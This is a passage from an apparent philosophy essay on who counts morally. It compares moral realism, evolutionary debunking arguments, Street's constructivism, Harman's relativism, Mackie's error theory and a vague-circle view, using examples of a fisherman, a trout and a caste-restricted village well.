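Moral realists think that people discover who counts. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), the philosopher Sharon Street defines realism as the view that at least some truths about value hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes, such as desires, feelings of approval and considered judgments. Realists think that, given what Hitler valued, he was depraved whatever anyone thinks about it, even after reflection. His depravity still depends partly on his own attitudes, since he would not have been depraved if he had valued peace and human rights.

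Some realists think moral facts are natural facts, much as water is H₂O. On this view, the fact that a trout's interests count might just be the fact that it can suffer. Other realists think moral facts are a separate kind of fact that science cannot describe.

Realism puts reformers in a strong position. If low-caste people count equally, they did so before Anita was born, and the village was wrong even when everyone in it agreed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004), people who believe in objective moral truth usually explain disagreement by saying at least one side has made a factual or logical mistake, often because of prejudice or self-interest. This convincingly explains the view of a villager who says low-caste people would dirty the water.

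It is less convincing about Karl, who agrees with Ruth that the hook hurts and that nobody needs the fish. A realist who thinks Karl is wrong has to say that he has missed a moral fact and explain how Ruth noticed it.

R. M. Hare imagined two worlds in which people care about exactly the same things, one with objective values and one without, and he could see no difference between them. Mackie, who did not believe in objective values himself, thought there was one. In *Extract 8* (2017), an online reprint of part of his 1977 book *Ethics*, he replies that in the first world a person could come to care about something merely by finding something out. If trout objectively mattered, Karl could learn that they did, whereas in the second world he could only develop a new feeling about them.

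### Did evolution draw the circle?

Street doubts that we could have learned such facts, given that evolution shaped our values. A creature that treated danger as a reason to go ahead would soon die, and one that attacked its own young would leave few descendants. So we should expect most people to think, as they do, that they owe more to their children than to strangers and that they should return favours.

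Street argues that natural selection shaped simple tendencies, such as a chimpanzee's inclination to help another that has groomed it, rather than finished moral opinions. These tendencies influenced the judgments that humans later put into words. If we had evolved more like lions, men might feel that they had to kill other men's children, and the mothers might not hold it against them. Street admits that the details of our evolutionary history are speculative, but her argument depends only on the outline.

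A realist has to explain how these evolutionary pressures relate to the independent moral truths. If there is no relation, trusting our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We might arrive, but only by luck. A realist can answer that we also reflect on our values, as a sailor can use a compass. Street replies that we can test a value only against our other values. If evolution has distorted all of them, we are checking unreliable judgments against each other.

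The realist could say instead that evolution led us towards the truth, because ancestors who could recognize moral truths were more likely to survive. Derek Parfit suggested that nature may have selected humans for responding to reasons, as it selected cheetahs for speed. Street thinks this is poor science because a simpler explanation is available. Parents who feel they must feed their children do so, and the children survive. The feeling has this effect whether or not the parents are right about their duties, just as pulling a hand away from a hot stove protects the hand without any judgment.

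Street concludes that if realism were true, most of our moral beliefs would probably be mistaken. She finds this far-fetched and rejects realism. A realist could instead accept the conclusion and say that there is a correct moral circle but we have no good reason to think ours is close to it. Step 3 of the argument against universal morality, which says that nothing independent of the chooser settles who counts, would then be false, but that wouldn't help anyone decide whether to fish.

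### Is impartial concern an exception?

De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, reply that evolution does not explain all our moral beliefs equally well. It easily explains why people favour themselves, their relatives and their allies. The belief that a stranger's good matters as much as one's own is much harder to explain this way, since someone who acted on it would often help other people's descendants at the expense of their own. De Lazari-Radek and Singer think we reach this belief by using a general ability to reason, which evolved because it was useful in other ways.

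They use this to answer a question Sidgwick left open at the end of *Methods of Ethics*. He could not decide whether each person should pursue their own good or everyone's, since both principles seemed rational. If evolution explains the appeal of the first principle but not of the second, we have more reason to trust the second. Ruth could use this argument to challenge Karl's confidence that humans matter more than fish, much as Hopster challenged intuitions that favour one's own group.

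Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, objects that the argument also undermines beliefs that Singer needs. The impartial principle requires us to give everyone's good the same weight, but it doesn't specify what their good is. Ruth also has to believe that pain is bad, and few beliefs have a more obvious evolutionary explanation, since animals that avoid injury tend to leave more descendants. If an evolutionary origin is enough to discredit a belief, we have to stop trusting the belief that pain is bad, and Ruth loses her case for the trout. If we can keep that belief because it still seems true after careful thought, Karl can defend his loyalty to humans in the same way.

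De Lazari-Radek and Singer anticipated part of this problem. They said that if evolution could explain every theory of well-being, none would have an advantage, and we could choose between them on other grounds. Kahane compares this to members of a cult who disagree about why their leader is great, then discover that they believe he is great only because somebody brainwashed them. The cult members should not go back to arguing about which of his qualities is the best.

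Concern for distant strangers is hard to explain as an adaptation, and concern for an oak's own good is at least as hard. If that difficulty made a belief more trustworthy, biocentrists could also use the argument against Ruth. De Lazari-Radek and Singer treat the difficulty as only one condition for trusting an intuition, so they could reject biocentrism on other grounds, but those grounds would then determine who counts.

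Other philosophers doubt that impartial concern is special. Andes (2019), in *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology*, argues that we can debunk benevolence as well as self-interest. Crisp (2025), in a paper with the same title as de Lazari-Radek and Singer's, is more sceptical than they are, partly because thoughtful people disagree.

Realists have another reply to Street. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that if a claim such as "pain is bad" is true, evolution happened to push us towards a true belief. If the claim is false, we are mistaken anyway, and Darwin's theory adds no further problem. This may protect realism, but it doesn't tell us which beliefs are true. Karl can use the same reasoning to argue that if humans do matter more than fish, evolution pushed him in the right direction.

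### Constructivism

Kahane suspects that many people would rather give up realism than the belief that pain is bad. Street's own theory lets them do that. *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?* (Street 2010) defends constructivism, the view that what a person should do follows from their *practical standpoint*, meaning roughly everything they already value. On one version, Karl has a reason to spare trout if he would judge that he had one after learning the facts and making his values fit together. Evolution doesn't threaten this theory, because on it there are no independent truths that our values could fail to match.

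A person's moral judgments can still be wrong. *Constructivism about Reasons Part 3* (2010), a summary of Street's theory, explains that a judgment is correct if it withstands scrutiny, not merely because somebody holds it. Perhaps Karl deeply objects to needless pain in anything that feels, and makes an exception for fish only because his father took him fishing. If so, he has had a reason to stop fishing all along.

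This theory supports Anita up to a point. What she has reason to do depends on her own values, so it doesn't matter that the whole village disagrees. She can also tell many of her neighbours that they are mistaken, because their rule depends on false beliefs about dirt or conflicts with other things they care about. But a villager whose values fit together perfectly, and who cares about birth for its own sake, is making no mistake. Street accepts that even an imaginary, fully consistent Caligula who wants to torture people for fun has no reason to stop, though the rest of us have excellent reasons to stop him.

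Korsgaard and other Kantian constructivists want to avoid that conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics*, they ground moral obligations in the nature of rational agents, so the same obligations bind every rational being. Caligula and the villager would then be wrong whatever they valued. But Kantians need an argument that reason alone requires these obligations. Birch's objection to Korsgaard on animals was that a creature could act rationally without valuing its own animal nature.

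### Relativism

In *Relativism, Truth, and Testing*, the philosopher Gilbert Harman thinks that right and wrong are relative in the way that motion is. A passenger asleep on a train is at rest relative to her seat and moving relative to the track, and there is no further question about whether she is *really* moving. Similarly, Harman thinks an act is wrong only relative to a moral framework, which is a set of demands that a person has strong reasons to follow.

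In one of Harman's examples, Jack has a vegetarian framework and says that eating meat is wrong, while Jill has a different framework and says that it isn't. Harman counts both statements as true, each in relation to the speaker's own framework, so they don't contradict each other even though they sound as if they do. He compares them to Jack saying "I am sick", which can be true even though Harman himself is well.

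Harman had given an argument for this kind of view earlier. Harman (1978), in *What Is Moral Relativism?*, relies on two assumptions:

1. A moral demand applies to a person only if she accepts it, or would accept it but for ignorance of non-moral facts, poor reasoning or some non-moral mental defect.
2. Some people reject a demand that applies to others without any such failing, and no deeper demand that they share explains the difference.

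It follows that different people can be subject to different basic demands. He needs only one real case to support the second assumption, and the first case he chose was about who counts. He thought that typical middle-class Americans are subject to a demand not to make animals suffer needlessly. He also thought that typical Hopi people did not accept so strong a demand, and that they were neither ignorant nor irrational. He relied on a 1954 study by the philosopher Richard Brandt, which is weak evidence about a whole people. But Karl would work equally well as an example, since he knows everything relevant about the trout and is still happy to hook it.

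The first assumption is more doubtful. According to the encyclopedia's entry on relativism, many philosophers think a moral judgment can apply to someone who has no motive to follow it. People's intuitions about this seem to differ. To find out who is intuitively a relativist, Harman describes invulnerable Martians who don't care about humans and have no reason to avoid hurting us, and asks whether it would be wrong for them to hurt us. Some students say no. Some say yes but change their minds when he reminds them that the Martians have no reason to refrain. Others insist that the Martians must have a *moral* reason, even if sparing us would do them no good.

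Karl's relation to the trout is rather like the Martians' relation to us, since he has nothing to fear from it and doesn't care about it. Anyone who agrees with the third group of students cannot use Harman's argument to excuse Karl.

Relativism has trouble explaining how a reformer can be right when her society disagrees. If moral truth were whatever a society believes, Ruth would be wrong until she won over the town. Most relativists can avoid this by saying that moral truth depends on what a society's fundamental standards imply, even if its members haven't noticed. Before the American Civil War, for example, opponents of slavery could appeal to values that many Americans already held. Ruth can likewise appeal to the town's rule against needless harm. But if the town's fundamental standard protects only mammals, she has nothing to appeal to. If she persuaded people anyway, the town's morality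 would change, but a relativist could not easily call that progress.

Harman also thinks it is a misuse of language to judge someone by a morality they don't accept. On his view, Ruth can say that it would be wrong for *her* to hook a trout, but once she understands Karl's framework, she can't say that it is wrong for him. Most reformers mean more than that. Anita, for example, isn't just telling her neighbours that she would feel bad about guarding the well.

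A relativist must also explain whose standards are authoritative. Anita belongs to a caste, a village, a religion and a country, and their standards may conflict about the well. If the standards come from an agreement, low-caste people may have agreed only because they had little power to refuse. According to the encyclopedia, the choice of group is itself a morally significant question. So relativists face a version of the boundary problem, because they must choose a group's code before they can say who counts. In *What Is Harman Style Relativism*, the philosopher Stephen Stich was not even sure what a moral framework is.

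### Error theory

Bertrand Russell wrote in 1922 that we claim objectivity for all our ethical judgments, and that this makes them all false. Fisher quotes the remark in *Error theory*, at the start of a chapter on Mackie, who made the idea famous. When the villagers say that low-caste people must stay away from the well, they are expressing more than dislike. They think there is a real prohibition, which would exist even if nobody cared about it. According to Mackie, there are no such prohibitions.

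One of Mackie's arguments starts from moral disagreement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mackie's Arguments for the Moral Error Theory*, he thought that cultures disagree about things like monogamy because their moral judgments reflect how they live. He found this more plausible than the idea that some cultures have a poorer view of the moral facts. His explanation fits the fishing town well, since people who grow up fishing will probably approve of fishing.

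His other main argument is that objective values would be very strange. *The Argument from Queerness* describes it as a group of arguments that such values have no place in a scientific view of the world. In Plato's philosophy, anyone who truly saw what was good would pursue it, whatever else they wanted. Something about the trout would have to require Karl to put down his rod and give him a reason to do so even if he didn't care. Nothing biologists know about trout seems to be like that. A realist can reply that we also ought to believe what logic requires, whether or not we want to, and few people think logic is an illusion.

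Mackie saw that wider agreement would not remove the error. If everyone in the world came to value trout, sharing that value would not make it objective. Someone can also apply the same rule to every similar case while recognizing that approving and condemning are just things he does.

On the usual reading of Mackie's error theory, Anita's claim that the ban is wrong is false, and so is her neighbours' claim that low-caste people have a duty to obey it. If the theory is right, neither the ban nor the campaign against it has moral authority.

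Berker (2019), in *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist*, thinks this reading is a mistake. He counts 46 places in the relevant chapter where Mackie says there are no *objective* values, but none where he says there are no moral values. Mackie also spent much of the book defending a moral theory, which Harman joked was like proving that God does not exist and then discussing whether he is wise. Berker thinks that Mackie, who wrote that morality is "not to be discovered but to be made", believed moral values were real but depended on human concerns.

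If that is right, Anita is proposing a new rule and giving reasons for it, such as how far people now have to walk for water. Her reasons will persuade only people who care about them. This may be a fair description of how reform works, but few reformers would describe their own work this way. Frederick Douglass, for example, said that slaves had always counted, not that they should start to count.

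### A vague moral circle

"Counts morally" may be a vague term, like "tall", which would be a middle position between one correct circle and none. A standard way to handle vague terms, which philosophers call *supervaluationism*, is to consider every acceptable way of making the term precise. A man who is 2 metres tall counts as tall under all of them, so he is definitely tall. A man who is 1.78 metres tall counts as tall under some but not others, so there is no definite answer.

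The same method works for the moral circle. Let *C* be the set of admissible circles, each with its own weights for the beings inside it. Then an act is

- *determinately wrong* if it is wrong on every circle in *C*,
- *determinately permissible* if it is permissible on every circle in *C*, and
- *indeterminate* if the circles disagree.

Suppose a man sets fire to a dry forest beside a village because he likes to watch flames. He endangers the villagers and kills animals and trees, so his act is determinately wrong, that is, wrong whether we count the interests of only humans, every animal that feels, or every living thing.

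Karl's fishing has a net value of 2 − 10*w* in the invented numbers, where *w* is the weight of a trout's pain. If the admissible weights run from 0 to 0.5, the total is positive for some circles and negative for others, so whether the fishing is wrong is indeterminate. Ruth would then have no basis for saying that Karl is definitely doing wrong, nor would Karl have any for saying that he definitely isn't.

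Even where there is no definite answer to whether a trout's interests count, some claims about trout can be definitely true. A trout and a salmon are alike in every way that seems to matter, so any admissible circle that includes one will include the other. Karl therefore can't decide on Saturday that trout don't count, so that he can catch them, and on Sunday that salmon do, so that he can condemn a salmon farm.

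This differs from relativism. Harman says that borderline cases are not enough for his view, which holds that conflicting judgments can both be *fully* correct. Realists can accept some vagueness without giving up objective truth, just as there are objective facts about height even though "tall" is vague. The summary of Street's theory also allows that some judgments have no determinate answer.

But the comparison with "tall" has limits. People who disagree about whether a man of 1.78 metres is tall usually don't mind much. A sentientist and a biocentrist disagree about what makes a being count at all. A healthy oak clearly counts for the biocentrist and clearly doesn't for the sentientist, so it isn't a borderline case on either view. Vagueness is a natural explanation for the unclear status of a worm that may be barely sentient. To explain the disagreement about oaks in the same way, we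 would have to say that morality itself doesn't settle whether a being must feel or only be alive to count.

### Who decides which circles are admissible?

The result for Karl depends heavily on which circles are in *C*. His fishing is determinately wrong if the admissible weights for trout run from 0.3 to 1, and determinately permissible if they run from 0 to 0.1. So someone or something has to set the limits, which raises the original question again in a milder form.

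We could try to set the limits without making moral judgments, by removing only circles that rest on false beliefs or inconsistent reasoning. That would exclude the circles of many slave owners and most of Anita's neighbours, but not the circle of a consistent egoist, which contains only himself. If only his interests count, it is fine for him to kill a person to pay for a holiday, as long as he can get away with it. So if his circle is admissible, almost no harm to other people is determinately wrong, including that murder.

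To exclude the egoist's circle, we need a moral judgment, such as that other people's suffering matters. Nearly everyone will accept that judgment, but each of the four accounts explains it differently. A realist will say the egoist's circle is false. A relativist will say it is inadmissible within our framework, although a framework that includes caste might also exclude Anita's circle. For Street, the answer depends on which circles survive scrutiny from a person's own standpoint, so an egoist could have a different *C* from ours. Mackie, as Berker reads him, would say we have to decide. The vague circle therefore adds to these theories but can't replace them.

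All of them can accept step 1 of the argument against universal morality, that a standard needs something to settle who counts, and step 2, that different answers give different verdicts. They disagree about step 3 and about whether step 4, that no moral standard is universal, follows. In the table, "universal" means that one standard binds every agent.

| View | Step 3: nothing independent of the chooser settles who counts | Step 4: no moral standard is universal |
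|---|---|---|
| Realism | Rejects | Rejects |
| Kantian constructivism | Rejects, because reason settles it | Rejects |
| Street's constructivism | Accepts, but the chooser can be mistaken | Accepts, unless everyone's values happen to support the same standard |
| Harman's relativism | Accepts, at least for animals | Accepts for some demands and leaves room for others that bind everyone |
| Mackie's error theory | Accepts | Accepts for objective standards, though people can make a shared one |
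| One standard with a vague circle | Accepts only for disputed beings | Rejects |

Street's position on step 3 depends on what "independent of the chooser" means. Karl's deeper values may require him to count the trout's interests even while he sincerely denies that he must, so the answer doesn't depend on what he decides at the lake. But it still depends on his values, because an angler with different values could be right to keep fishing.

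The last row is close to Gert's view that one morality binds everyone but leaves open some questions about whom it protects. If one of those questions is whether it protects trout, a town writing fishing rules could choose either answer without making a moral mistake, provided both are admissible.
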